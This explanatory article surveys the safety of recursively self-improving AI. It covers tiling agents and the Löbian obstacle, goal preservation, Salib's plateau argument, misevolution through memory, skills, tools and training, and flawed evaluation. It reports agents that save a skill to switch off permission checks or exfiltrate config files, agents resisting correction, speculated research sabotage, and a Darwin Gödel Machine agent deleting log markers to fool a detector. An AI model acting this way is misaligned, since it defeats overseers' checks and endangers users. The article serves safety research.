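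Requiring proof also greatly limits the changes the machine can make. Any consistent formal system strong enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, so the machine has to pass up some changes that would help, along with those whose proofs would take too long to find. Schmidhuber adds that physical hardware makes errors, so a realistic version could only prove that a change will probably help.

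### Why a proof-based agent cannot trust its equal

A more basic difficulty arises when the rewritten machine will itself act on proofs. To predict that it will act well, the present version needs some reason to trust proofs it has not seen. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes this as a special kind of principal-agent problem, in which the principal designs an agent much more intelligent than itself. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied a simple version of the problem in their 2013 paper *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*. An agent "tiles" if it can approve a successor like itself, which can approve its own successor, and so on.

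*Walkthrough of the Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, an explanation of that paper on the forum LessWrong, sets out the difficulty. A parent and its child both reason in a formal system $T$ that includes ordinary arithmetic. The child takes an action only after proving in $T$ that the action is safe. Write $\Box\varphi$ for "$T$ contains a proof of $\varphi$". The parent reads the child's code and concludes

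$$\text{child does } x \;\rightarrow\; \Box\,\mathrm{Safe}(x)$$

To approve the child, the parent must infer $\mathrm{Safe}(x)$ from $\Box\,\mathrm{Safe}(x)$. Löb's theorem restricts this step, even though the parent routinely relies on proofs in $T$. The theorem states that if $T$ proves $\Box\varphi \rightarrow \varphi$, then $T$ already proves $\varphi$.

1. Suppose that $T$ proves $\Box\varphi \rightarrow \varphi$.
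2. Construct a sentence $L$ that is equivalent to "if $T$ proves $L$, then $\varphi$". Any system with enough arithmetic contains such sentences.
3. If $T$ proves $L$, then $T$ proves $\Box L \rightarrow \varphi$. It can also check its own proof of $L$, so it proves $\Box L$, and therefore $\varphi$. $T$ can follow this reasoning itself, so it proves $\Box L \rightarrow \Box\varphi$.
4. With the supposition in step 1, $T$ now proves $\Box L \rightarrow \varphi$.
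5. But that is what $L$ means, so $T$ has proved $L$. It therefore proves $\Box L$ as well, and with step 4 it proves $\varphi$.

The parent can thus prove "if the child proves this action safe, it is safe" only for actions the parent can already prove safe. That does not help with a cleverer child, whose actions the parent cannot predict one by one. If the parent adopted the principle for all actions, $T$ would prove every action safe, including disastrous ones.

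One response is to give the child a weaker proof system, because a stronger system can prove that a weaker one's theorems are true. But then each generation can prove less than the last, and the chain always ends after finitely many steps. The hydra game, in which a player cuts heads off a monster that grows new ones, shows what a weaker system can lose. Ordinary arithmetic can prove that the player always wins against a hydra of any given height, but it cannot prove this for all heights at once. A system that also assumes that whatever arithmetic proves is true can prove it for all heights.

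Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found two rather odd constructions in which the agents do not get weaker. In one, each version trusts the next as long as a certain condition holds. The condition always does hold, but no version can prove that it always will. The drawback is that the agent believes that a standard foundation of mathematics is contradictory. In the other, the agent's trust depends on an unknown number that falls by one with each generation. Outsiders can see that this number may be as large as they like, but it is unclear what it would mean to the agent. Nik Weaver, in *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013), called the constructions "clever" but noted their "nonstandard flavor". His own approach lets the successor think but not act, which could amount to limiting which parts of its own code a machine may rewrite. *Löb-Safe Logics for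 Reflective Agents* (2024) showed that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent for agents that reason about themselves, and presented two that avoid the obstacle.

This shows only that one kind of guarantee is unavailable, at least in its obvious form, not that a self-modifying system will lose its goals. People trust each other and their tools without such a guarantee. The reason to want one here is that a system may change itself many times, and small risks accumulate. If each change has a 0.1 per cent chance of corrupting the goal and nobody repairs the damage, the chance that the goal survives a thousand changes is $0.999^{1000}$, or about 37 per cent.

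*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* examines what happens when an agent acts without certainty. It starts from a 2025 theorem by Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, who assumed an agent with unlimited logical insight. If the agent can instead misjudge by up to $\varepsilon$ how well its future self will choose, the theorem's guarantee weakens by only $\varepsilon$. This is encouraging, but the error remains unless the agent learns to remove it.

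### When a rational agent leaves its goal alone

Löb's theorem concerns what an agent can prove about a successor. Whether the agent would want to change its goal in the first place is a separate matter, and Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, give the clearest answer. Their agents can make any change to themselves at any time, and value an action by

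$$Q = E[\,u + \gamma V\,]$$

where $u$ is the utility of the next step, $V$ is the value of everything after it, and $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, is the weight on the future. An agent that can change itself also needs a rule for whose utility function to use and whose future choices to predict. Everitt and colleagues compare three rules.

| Agent | Judges the future by | Predicts the future choices of | Result |
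|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The goal it will have then | Either version, with the same result | Adopts a goal that anything satisfies |
| Ignorant | Its present goal | Its present version | Is indifferent to changes, and may damage itself |
| Realistic | Its present goal | The version it will have become | Makes only harmless changes |

One example is a chess program that enters its moves as text. Because of a bug in the interface, a certain command replaces the program's utility function with the constant 1. A hedonistic agent would choose this command over any chess move, because every later step would then score 1 and the total would be $1 + \gamma + \gamma^2 + \dots = 1/(1-\gamma)$, the highest possible value. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the total is 10. A realistic agent would not enter the command, because a version of itself with constant utility would play worse chess.

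Under the theorem for realistic agents, if the first version acts optimally, every later version will also act optimally by the original goal, in any situation that actually comes up. Bill Hibbard had proved something similar in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011), for an agent that changes itself only when it strictly gains by doing so. Everitt and colleagues drop that condition. They concede that a realistic agent does well by its original goal almost by definition, since the definition already includes correct predictions and a fixed standard. The more useful finding is that a designer who forgets about self-modification can easily end up with one of the other two agents.

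Goal preservation also has a drawback, because a realistic agent resists correction. If its designers got the utility function wrong and want to fix it, the agent has the same reason to stop them as it has to avoid the chess bug. If it is supposed to learn its goal gradually, it may turn itself into an agent that no longer learns. The theorem also does not rule out the agent hacking the chess program to report wins that never happened, since this leaves the utility function unchanged.

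The model also assumes that the agent knows what each change to itself will do, which is usually not true of self-improvement in practice. It further assumes that the world responds only to the agent's actions and not directly to its goals, which is false in the blackmail case.

### Salib's argument that AI would hold back

If an agent is trying to keep its goal but cannot tell how an improvement would affect that goal, perhaps it should not improve itself at all. The law professor Peter Salib builds on this conflict between Omohundro's two drives in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024). He argues that a more capable AI threatens the AI that makes it for the same reasons that it threatens people. He uses words such as "fear" and "want" as shorthand for how such systems would act.

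Salib's example is an AI that makes paper clips and considers building a better AI. A successor with a different goal, such as collecting steel, is an obvious danger. Copying the goal may not help, because the two systems would compete for metal if each got credit only for its own clips. Even if both share a single objective function, their goals may still differ, because training rewards behaviour and does not install a goal directly. The first system may have come to value bending metal into clips, while the second discovers casting and comes to value that. The second would then be a failure by the first one's standards, even though it makes more clips.

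Researchers have observed this sort of slippage, which they call goal misgeneralisation. Salib cites an experiment by Langosco and colleagues in which an AI was rewarded for opening chests with keys. Keys were scarce during training, so the AI learned to collect them all. When tested with twice as many keys as chests, it still collected every key, although half were useless.

Salib then considers the order in which an AI might gain three abilities: improving itself, recognising the risk in doing so, and aligning its successors with its own goals. He thinks recognising the risk is the easiest, because self-improvement requires the same self-knowledge as well as considerable expertise. Alignment is the hardest, in his view, because few of the possible capable successors would be aligned. An AI of roughly human ability would therefore see the danger before it could remove it, and would wait.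 Salib predicts a plateau at about that level, "at least if AIs have their way", which would give people a realistic chance of solving alignment first.

The weak point is the step from seeing a risk to refusing it. Let $V_0$ be what the system expects to achieve, by its own goal, if it stays as it is, and $V_1$ what a faithful successor would achieve. Let $p$ be the chance that the successor is faithful, and suppose that an unfaithful one achieves nothing. Building the successor is then worthwhile if

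$$pV_1 > V_0$$

If a faithful successor would achieve ten times as much, the system should go ahead whenever $p$ is above 10 per cent. Salib shows that self-improvement poses a risk to the system itself that earlier accounts had mostly overlooked, but he doesn't show that this risk usually outweighs the gain. His evidence that AI can recognise the risk is also thin, since it shows only that GPT-4 could explain the argument when asked, not that it would act on it.

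### Which systems the argument covers

The argument applies even to a system that does not care about its own survival. If it wants paper clips to exist and does not mind who makes them, it will accept being replaced by a successor that shares this goal, as Salib allows, but will object to one that does not. Caring about its own survival would only add to its reluctance. Omohundro observed in *Rational agents have universal drives* (Self-Aware Systems, 2013) that systems will be more certain of their own commitment to their goals than of anyone else's. But the argument does not apply to a system that cares only about finishing its present task, because its successor's values do not matter to it.

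Salib also accepts that a system which can verify its successor has no reason to wait. The Löbian obstacle seems to support his argument, because even a perfect reasoner has trouble proving that its equal is safe. But by the inequality above, a system that weighs risks does not need proof. It can also choose changes that are easier to check. The Darwin Gödel Machine, for example, rewrites its scaffold but not the model's parameters, so it avoids the retraining on which Salib's best examples depend. New tools may still change how an agent behaves, but the agent could test for that and reverse the change.

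Salib's argument applies least to systems that do as people tell them. His target is the classic picture of a rational agent that improves itself for its own ends, so he excludes AI that people use as a tool to improve AI. Most recursive self-improvement now under way is the kind he excludes. Claude can do a quarter of Anthropic's research under supervision without having the goal of creating a successor, so the current acceleration does not refute the plateau he predicts. But it does mean that the plateau would offer little protection, because people can push AI past it.

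A system might instead only appear obedient while having other goals of its own. Salib suggests that such systems might stall human research by corrupting data, planting bugs and producing illusory results, and that this might save people from building a superintelligence. This offers little reassurance, because a system that sabotages research to protect its goals would have the same reason to sabotage an attempt to correct them. Everitt's realistic agent poses the same problem.

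Rivals weaken the argument further. Salib thinks that AI systems might agree to hold back more easily than people do, because they would be few at first and could show each other their code. He suggests that the situation may resemble a stag hunt, a game with one stable outcome in which everyone holds back and another in which everyone builds because the others do. But reading another system's plans from its code, which he concedes in a note may be a hard problem, may require the ability to interpret networks, and he argues that successors are hard to align because that ability is missing. Developers will also probably replace a system that refuses to improve with a model they trained without its help, which lowers $V_0$ in the inequality. The system might then do better by taking part and trying to influence what its successor values.

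### From ideal agents to trained networks

Any trained network can be described as an agent with a utility function. Everitt and colleagues point out that any behaviour is optimal for some utility function, namely one that gives the maximum score to exactly that behaviour. The description therefore gives us almost no information about the network. The theorems are informative about a network only if it has a goal that it uses to compare possible futures, and whether a given network has one is an empirical question.

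Training is also a different kind of change from those in the theorems. In Everitt's model, the agent chooses its next version. The model excludes changes made by others and does not count ordinary learning as self-modification. When a laboratory trains a network, an algorithm adjusts billions of parameters to improve a score, and the resulting goals are hard to determine from the parameters. A network could therefore meet every condition under which an agent would choose to keep its goal, and still lose that goal in a training run it helped to design.

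Omohundro's argument applies to trained models better than the formal results do, because it does not require perfect rationality. If a model plans well ahead, understands that a training run will change it, and cares about what happens afterwards, it has some reason to resist the change. Developers can test for each of these properties.

The Gödel machine's standard of proof hardly carries over, because nobody can yet write down axioms that would prove a retrained language model harmless. Statistical tests can partly replace proof. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (2026) presents a system that keeps its base model frozen and changes only a small add-on and the surrounding software. It accepts only changes that pass a statistical test, with a fixed error budget for the whole process. Keeping the base model frozen makes this manageable but also limits the gains, because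 the test can only select among behaviours that the model already produces. A laboratory that trains a new model for each generation works without this restriction.

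## How losses of safety are passed on through successive updates

A system can become less safe even if its goal stays the same. An update that makes it better at its work may remove a safeguard as a side effect, and later versions then build on the less safe system. Gong and colleagues illustrate this with two coding agents that find the same way around a permission check. One uses it once and stores nothing, so the failure ends with the task. The other saves it as a skill, a written procedure that it can reuse, so the failure persists after the task ends.

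Suppose the second agent has to fix a program that crashes because it lacks permission to write to a protected folder. The agent tries several repairs, one of which switches off the permission check (variation). The repaired program passes its tests, which do not cover permissions, so the loop keeps that repair (selection). The agent stores the repair as a general skill for fixing write errors, and later tasks use it (inheritance). A model trained on records of those tasks may also learn to switch off the check, and deleting the skill would then no longer remove the behaviour.

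Gong and colleagues put a number on the part that selection plays. Let $q_k$ be the weight of candidate $k$ among the proposed changes, $p_k$ its weight after selection, and $r_k$ the rate of harmful actions if the system adopts it. Selection then shifts the risk by

$$\Delta_{\text{sel}} = \sum_k p_k r_k - \sum_k q_k r_k$$

If two equally weighted proposals have rates of 10 and 30 per cent, their average is 20 per cent. If a loop always accepts the riskier one, perhaps because it completes more tasks, the resulting rate is 10 percentage points above that average. A laboratory can calculate this difference only if it keeps and tests the proposals it rejected.

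How far a fault spreads depends on where the system stores it. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey by Chen, Wang and Qu, points out that a mistake in a single answer disappears and that developers can roll back a bad update to a model, while a corrupted skill in a shared library spreads. But rolling back a model is enough only if nobody has already trained a successor on its output.

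### Six forms of risk and four units of analysis

Gong and colleagues describe six forms that such risks can take. They overlap, and they do not follow a fixed order.

| Form | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Intent drift | The agent's working priorities move away from the intended ones | A research agent comes to favour publishable findings over replication |
| Error accumulation and amplification | Later updates build on earlier mistakes | An inaccurate summary becomes the basis for new skills |
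| Experience contamination | False, biased or planted information enters stored experience | An agent acts on a false memory of having permission |
| Safety-property erosion | A constraint weakens while performance improves | A retrained model solves more tasks but refuses fewer harmful requests |
| Evaluator drift and selection distortion | The evaluator changes, or a fixed one keeps favouring unsafe updates | A grader learns from outputs it approved earlier and keeps its blind spots |
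| Risk inheritance and propagation | Unsafe tendencies reach successors or other systems | A model learns a shortcut from an agent's records |

The permission shortcut could match several items on the list at once, so the list works better as a checklist than as a set of separate diagnoses.

To find such risks, Gong and colleagues propose four units of analysis. A state is one version of the system, and a test of it might count how often that version bypasses permissions. An update is an accepted change from one version to the next. To measure its effect on a risk $r$, an evaluator tests both versions with the same judge $J^{\star}$ in the same environment $E^{\star}$:

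$$\Delta r_t = r(S_{t+1}; J^{\star}, E^{\star}) - r(S_t; J^{\star}, E^{\star})$$

A trajectory is a longer run of versions, which can reveal a slow decline or a fault that returns after a repair. A lineage is the family tree of everything derived from a version, including skills, datasets and successor models.

A rise in risk after an update does not prove that the update caused it. A better test than comparing risk before and after is to run two copies of the system from the same starting point and freeze one kind of update, such as writing to memory, in one of them. Similarly, several successors with the same fault may have inherited it, or each may have picked it up from the same outside source. Records of what each successor was built from can suggest how the fault spread, but researchers still have to test the descendants.

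### Losses through memory and skills

*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) gave the first broad evidence that agents can lose safety this way without an attacker. The paper defines misevolution as harmful change that arises through an agent's own self-improvement, and looks for it along four routes: the agent's model, memory, tools and workflow.

An agent's memory can make it less safe even when its model's parameters don't change. SE-Agent, a coding agent built on the open model Qwen3-Coder-480B, spent three rounds on ordinary software repairs from SWE-bench and distilled strategies from its own attempts. With these strategies in its prompt, its refusal rate for requests to write harmful software fell from 99.4 to 54.4 per cent, and the share of requests that succeeded rose from 0.6 to 20.6 per cent.

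In another experiment, Shao and colleagues wrote 40 short histories of an agent's actions in sales, customer service, medicine and finance, including the ratings it received. They gave these to seven leading models along with a new request. Models such as Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro repeated what had earned good ratings, against the interests of the user or the business, in more than 60 per cent of cases. No model did so without the histories. In one case, Gemini 2.5 Pro reassured a user who had been shot and suggested deep breathing. Because the researchers invented the histories, the experiment shows that models can draw such lessons, but not how often they would draw them from real records.

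In a live simulation of customer service, which was closer to real use, the agent's behaviour stayed stable for dozens of rounds, and a test at round 50 would have found little wrong. At round 60 it became much less safe. Shortly before, the agent had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, and from then on it treated refunds as a way to get good ratings.

*On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides the best later support for the memory route. Agents built on seven models, including GPT-4o and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, gathered experience only from harmless web and household tasks. Their success rate on harmful tasks then rose for every model on all three benchmarks, by about 2 to 14 percentage points. Claude 4.5 Sonnet went from 17 to 23 per cent on a web-browsing test and from 30 to 39 per cent in a simulated household.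 These increases are smaller than the 20 points for SE-Agent, which is a single case, but they are consistent across models and benchmarks.

Stored experience makes the prompt longer, which might weaken safety by itself. To check this, Zhao and colleagues replaced the experience with extra instructions of the same length. On the web-browsing test, GPT-4o completed 37 per cent of harmful tasks before it had any experience, 51 per cent with experience and 38 per cent with the extra instructions. The loss of safety therefore came from the content of the experience, which mostly described how to get a task done and hardly ever when to stop. Retrieving more experience at once made the agent less safe.

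Some of the measured decline in safety occurred because experience taught the agent the right output format, not because it became less cautious. The agent then completed harmful tasks that it had previously failed. This explained 39 per cent of the cases in which Claude 4.5 Sonnet switched from safe to unsafe in the household test. Such an agent is more dangerous than before, but its earlier safety score was partly the result of formatting errors.

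Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Practice Makes Unsafe*, tested a case very close to the permission example. In one illustration, a user asks a coding agent for a script that sends local configuration files, which may contain passwords, to a team address whenever a programmer uses the project's version control. The user also asks the agent to save the script as the standard. Many tasks later, a user in a new session asks only for the standard scripts, and the agent installs one that sends the files to an outside address.

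Mao and colleagues built 25 episodes of 21 tasks each. For the first 18 tasks, blocks of malicious requests alternated with related harmless ones, and the agent updated its skills after every block. The researchers then wiped everything except the skill library and started a new session with three harmless tasks, which an agent without the skills had completed safely. Any harm in this session should have come through the library. All 21 combinations of agent and skill-learning method wrote unsafe skills, and 15 caused harm in the new session.

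That result does not show how often this would happen in ordinary use, because an outsider supplied the malicious requests, the researchers built the episodes around patterns that had already produced the failure, and every agent ran on the same model, MiniMax-M2.7. The more general finding is that a developer who chose a method by usefulness alone could easily pick a dangerous one, since learning skills made the agents more useful in 15 combinations and more harmful on the malicious tasks in 17.

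### Losses through tools and workflows

An agent may also write a tool for one job and reuse it for a riskier one. Shao and colleagues gave agents built on eight models 25 pairs of tasks. In one pair, the first task was to unpack an archive, and the second involved another archive whose file names might point outside the chosen folder, so a careless tool could overwrite system files. The agents handled the second task in a pair unsafely in 56 to 76 per cent of cases, depending on the model, with an average of 65.5 per cent. Sometimes the tool was faulty, and sometimes the agent skipped a necessary check when using a sound one. These figures show that agents reuse tools carelessly, but not that they became more careless over time.

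The workflow experiment did find a decline in safety. Shao and colleagues used an optimiser called AFlow to rearrange the steps of a coding agent over 20 rounds, judging each arrangement by its score on harmless programming problems. The best arrangement looked innocuous, as it generated three answers to each request and then picked or combined the best. But the agent's refusal rate for harmful requests fell from 36.3 to 5.6 per cent, and the share it carried out successfully rose from 54.4 to 83.1 per cent.

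Simple probability can explain most of this. If each attempt has a 36.3 per cent chance of refusal and the final step selects any full answer over a refusal, the agent refuses only when all three attempts do. If the attempts are independent, this happens in $0.363^3$, or 4.8 per cent, of cases. The close match with 5.6 per cent may be partly luck, since attempts at the same request tend to have the same outcome. Still, the calculation shows how an agent can lose most of its refusals even though the underlying model refuses as often as before, so a test of the model alone would miss the change.

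### Losses through training

When a system changes its own parameters, nobody can find the fault by reading a list of skills. Shao and colleagues studied Absolute Zero, a method in which a model sets itself coding problems and learns by solving them. The model's safety, tested every ten steps over 200 steps of training, declined gradually, unlike the refund agent's sudden collapse. Another self-trained agent, which operates a computer, stopped refusing harmful instructions and no longer avoided phishing websites.

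Ordinary fine-tuning can have a similar effect. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025), by Alssum and colleagues, reports that two small open models became easier to misuse after training on harmless datasets of mathematics problems, sentiment labels and code. The paper treats this as a kind of forgetting, in which new learning overwrites the earlier safety training.

*Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation* (Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang, 2026) describes the experiment closest to real recursion. In self-distillation, one model acts as both teacher and student. The teacher sees a prompt and a cue, while the student sees only the prompt and learns to answer as the teacher would. The updated student then becomes the next teacher. The researchers used 20 harmful prompts that the models did not comply with at first, and added the single word "Excellent" as the cue.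 When the teacher wrote the training answers, compliance with 440 other harmful requests rose from 31 to 97 per cent for Qwen3 14B and from 26 to 94 per cent for Phi-4 14B. The models' performance in mathematics and instruction-following did not decline. Compliance also rose, to as much as 55 per cent for Qwen3 14B, when the student wrote the answers and a simulated user praised its refusals.

These numbers are close to a worst case, because they come from the stage of training at which the models scored as most harmful. Harmless prompts chosen at random had no such effect. Abdel Sadek and colleagues found harmless prompts that raised Qwen3 14B's compliance to 83 per cent, but only by searching for them with the help of a model that had already gone wrong. A laboratory would probably not assemble such a set by accident unless it was unlucky, but if it did, reading the prompts would not reveal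 the problem. The effect grew more severe as model size increased from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, so there is little reason to expect larger models to be immune.

### Traits that the data do not show

Training data can pass a trait on to a model even when the trait appears nowhere in the data. Alex Cloud and colleagues named this subliminal learning in 2025, and Nief, Fu and colleagues repeated and extended their experiment in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026).

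1. The researchers instruct a teacher model to love cats, for example, and ask it to continue lists of random numbers.
2. They discard every answer that contains anything except numbers and separators.
3. They train a student model on the remaining lists, without the instruction about cats.
4. They ask the student for its favourite animal, and it sometimes names cats far more often than before.

One proposed explanation is that a model's internal representations of numbers and animals are entangled, so training the student to imitate the teacher's slightly unusual choice of digits also shifts which animal it prefers. In a self-improving system, a successor could then inherit a fault from data that had passed every content check.

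Nief and colleagues found the effect to be fragile. It appeared when they trained the student with LoRA, which leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains a small add-on. The effect was strongest when the add-on was of intermediate size, and it vanished when they trained all the parameters. It also depended on the prompt. In one series using the add-on size that worked best, a student named wolves in 9 per cent of its answers before training. After training, it did so in 50 per cent when the test used the same opening instruction as the training, and in 13 per cent when the test left it out.

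A laboratory that retrains all of a successor's parameters may therefore face less risk from this route than the original finding suggested. But Nief and colleagues studied small open models and mostly preferences for animals. Cloud and colleagues had found the effect most reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. OpenAI does not disclose how its service fine-tunes these models, so outsiders cannot tell whether the same explanation applies to them. Until this is known, a laboratory should test the successor itself as well as inspect its data.

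### What repairs achieve, and what remains untested

Researchers have tried repairs along several of these routes. The table gives the results in per cent.

| Repair | Measure | Before self-improvement | After | After, with repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telling the agent to treat memories only as references | Refusals of harmful coding requests | 99.4 | 54.4 | 66.9 |
| Adding a safety instruction where the workflow combines answers | Refusals of harmful coding requests | 36.3 | 5.6 | 13.1 |
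| Extra safety training after self-training | Safe responses | Above 62.75 | 59.5 | 62.75 |
| Checking skills when the agent writes and retrieves them | Harm in a new session | 0 in a check run | 21.3 | 4.0 |

The first three repairs come from Shao and colleagues. The two instructions restored only about a quarter of the refusals the agents had lost. The skill check, by Mao and colleagues, did much better, probably because it removes the unsafe material instead of asking the agent to be careful with it. One model looks for dangerous passages in each new skill, and another can delete or narrow them but cannot add text. The system also records which skills were in use when harm occurred and retires those with a bad record. Deleting steps made the agent somewhat less useful in later sessions, so Mao and colleagues built a second version that also tests whether a shortened skill still works.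 That version kept usefulness within 1.3 points of the unrepaired agent's and still cut harm by 16 points.

*SkillHarness* (2026) instead attaches to each skill the conditions under which an agent may safely use it. This would directly address the permission example, where the agent stored a remedy without recording the circumstances that made it acceptable. According to Zhao and colleagues, storing examples of refusals also helps, but it makes agents refuse harmless requests.

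All of this evidence comes from models weaker than those laboratories now use to build successors. A stronger model might notice that a stored shortcut is unsafe, but Claude 4.5 Sonnet, which began with the lowest rate of harmful behaviour on both web tests, still became less safe on every test. The runs were also short. SE-Agent improved itself for three rounds. Some of Zhao and colleagues' runs went beyond 800 steps, with safety still declining, but a laboratory's lineage would extend over years and several model generations. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) has since included memory and tool misevolution in a broader risk assessment, which could make newer models easier to track.

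In most of these experiments, people chose the method for summarising experience, searching for workflows or training the model, and it stayed the same throughout. Absolute Zero is a partial exception, because the model also proposes the problems it learns from. The experiments therefore show that agents can retain and reuse faults, which is one part of the danger of recursive self-improvement. The most important gap is that they provide much less evidence about a system that also rewrites the procedure for making and accepting changes.

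### How small losses add up

A small risk of losing a safety constraint at each update accumulates, just as it does for a goal. If each update preserves the constraint with probability 0.99 and nobody repairs a broken version, only $0.99^{100}$, or about 37 per cent, of lineages still have it after 100 updates.

Now suppose that each broken version has a 9 per cent chance of repair at every update. If $x_t$ is the share of lineages with the constraint intact after $t$ updates, then

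$$x_{t+1} = 0.99\,x_t + 0.09\,(1 - x_t)$$

If every lineage starts intact, the solution is $x_t = 0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.9^t$, which settles at 90 per cent. A modest rate of repair therefore keeps the long-run share of broken systems at about 10 per cent, whereas without repair each lineage would be nearly certain to lose the constraint eventually and stay broken. Repair does not prevent the first failure, though. Over 100 updates, 63 per cent of lineages still lose the constraint at least once, and each loss lasts about 11 updates on average. That may be tolerable for a fault that wastes money, but not for one that could cause irreversible harm the first time it occurs.

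The calculation assumes that every update carries the same risk, regardless of what happened before. The self-distillation results suggest otherwise, since each weakened model taught the next. The calculation also assumes that all lineages are equally fragile. If half of them lost the constraint with probability 0.02 per update and the other half never did, the average risk per update would start at the same 1 per cent, but 57 per cent would survive 100 updates without repair instead of 37 per cent. Finally, the long-run share describes a typical moment only if lineages fail independently. If they all share one skill library, a single bad skill could break most of them together, even if the average over time remained 90 per cent.

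The model also assumes that an old fault is as likely to be repaired as a new one, although an old fault may already have spread into other skills and training data. It treats the 9 per cent chance of repair as fixed, while a self-improving system may change the procedure that finds and repairs faults. If one update reduced that chance to 1 per cent, the long-run share of intact lineages would fall from 90 to 50 per cent, even though ordinary updates had become no riskier.

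## How flawed evaluation steers self-improvement

An improvement loop keeps the changes that score well, so it improves whatever its evaluator measures. The coding agent's permission shortcut survived because its tests did not check permissions. Even an evaluator that measures the right thing makes random errors, and a loop that tries many candidates will tend to pick the ones whose scores those errors inflate. The problem gets worse if the system can influence its own score.

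### Picking the luckiest candidate

Suppose that a loop produces 100 versions of an agent, all equally good, and scores each on a test whose random error has a standard deviation of $s$. If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve, the best of the 100 looks about $2.5s$ better than it is. The best of 1,000 looks about $3.2s$ better. On a test of $n$ tasks, each of which a version passes with probability $p$,

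$$s = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

With 100 tasks and $p = 0.5$, $s$ is 5 percentage points, so the winner of 100 equally good candidates scores about 12.5 points too high. Testing 1,000 candidates raises this false gain to about 16 points, while testing 100 candidates on 400 tasks lowers it to about 6 points.

The same arithmetic gives a rough check on published results. The Self-Improving Coding Agent's score rose from 17 to 53 per cent. The survey *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports that this took 15 edits and that the test had 50 tasks. With so few tasks, $s$ is about 7 points, and the best of 15 equally good candidates would score about 12 points too high by chance. Luck could therefore explain perhaps a third of the 36-point rise.

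Candidates usually differ in true quality too, so part of the winner's lead is real. If true quality also follows a bell curve, with standard deviation $\tau$, the real share of the lead is on average

$$\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+s^2}$$

When $\tau$ equals $s$, half the lead is real. As a loop uses up the easy improvements, its candidates become more alike, so $\tau$ shrinks while $s$ stays the same. At $\tau = s/3$, only a tenth of the lead is real. Every round still produces an apparent winner, so the loop can appear to keep improving after it has nearly stopped.

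Testing the winner on tasks that were not used to choose it removes this bias, because its luck on the old tasks does not carry over. But if the loop uses the new scores to choose again, the bias returns. *SEAR* (2026), a paper on self-improving robots, cites work by Lin and colleagues that attributes a substantial fraction of the apparent self-improvement of language-model agents to lucky draws.

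### Reusing the same test

Most loops reuse one fixed test. Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* that this adds a further source of error. The updater designs later candidates in response to earlier results, so the candidates gradually come to fit the particular tasks in the test. Standard statistical corrections account for many candidates and rounds, but they assume that nobody designed the candidates using the test results.

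Sun and colleagues measured how often such errors get through. A small language model proposed up to eight changes per round to a program that predicts forest type from data about the land. The loop ran for 200 rounds and chose changes by their scores on 2,000 fixed examples. The researchers checked every accepted change on 50,000 examples that the loop never saw. Over 30 runs, a loop that simply kept the best-scoring change accepted about 390 changes, and 75 of them, nearly 20 per cent, brought no real improvement. When the loop scored changes on 10,000 examples instead, 71 of about 426 accepted changes still failed the check.

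Their own method, REUSE, compares each candidate with the current version on the same examples and counts only those where one succeeds and the other fails. Suppose a candidate corrects 30 errors and introduces 20 new ones. A fair coin gives at least 30 heads in 50 tosses about 10 per cent of the time, so this is weak evidence of improvement. REUSE requires much stronger evidence, and more of it as the run goes on. The updater receives only the loop's decision to accept or reject a change, not the score, which limits how closely later candidates can fit the test. REUSE accepted no false improvements in any of the runs.

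The false improvements wasted effort but did little damage to performance, at least on this task. The simple rule ended with a real gain of 7.04 percentage points and REUSE with 7.02, and the reused test overstated the simple rule's gain by only 0.43 points. The better reason to worry about selection error is that the simple rule made 13 changes per run to get what REUSE got from about three. If each change carries a small risk of weakening a safeguard, the simple rule creates that risk about four times as often for no extra benefit.

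Stricter acceptance rules can also block real progress. A cruder correction in the same experiment let through no false improvements but gained only 2.35 points with the smaller test. Similarly, *Beyond Endpoint Performance* (2026) found that safeguards reduced harmful updates in agents that revise their own skill documents, but the agents missed more of the useful ones. This trade-off may depend on the design. *SAGE* (Wang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) compares old and new versions task by task, because an edit can raise the average score while breaking tasks that the agent used to solve. Its rule penalises such losses more heavily than it rewards gains, and it still reached the highest final score in all 20 settings tested.

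No statistical method can find a fault that the test does not cover. Pu and colleagues describe an experiment in which a coding agent's existing tests caught only 25.3 per cent of the revisions that changed its behaviour. Even purpose-built tests caught only 59.9 per cent.

### When the system can affect its score

Reward hacking means scoring well by exploiting a flaw in the evaluation instead of doing the intended task. Zhang, Hu and colleagues found a clear case with the Darwin Gödel Machine. They had set it to reduce a fault in which the underlying model falsely claims to have used a tool, for example to run tests. Their detector looked for markers in the agent's logs. One agent reached a perfect score by removing the markers, against explicit instructions, so the detector found nothing even though the fault remained. The researchers could trace this because the system records every agent's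 ancestry and changes.

The evaluator in this case was fixed, but it relied on evidence that the agent produced and could change. Preventing a system from changing its evaluator is therefore not enough if the system still controls the evidence the evaluator uses.

A fresh test of the same kind would not have helped either, because a hack, unlike luck, carries over to every test with the same flaw. The second test has to measure the result differently to expose the hack, for instance by checking independently whether the tool ran.

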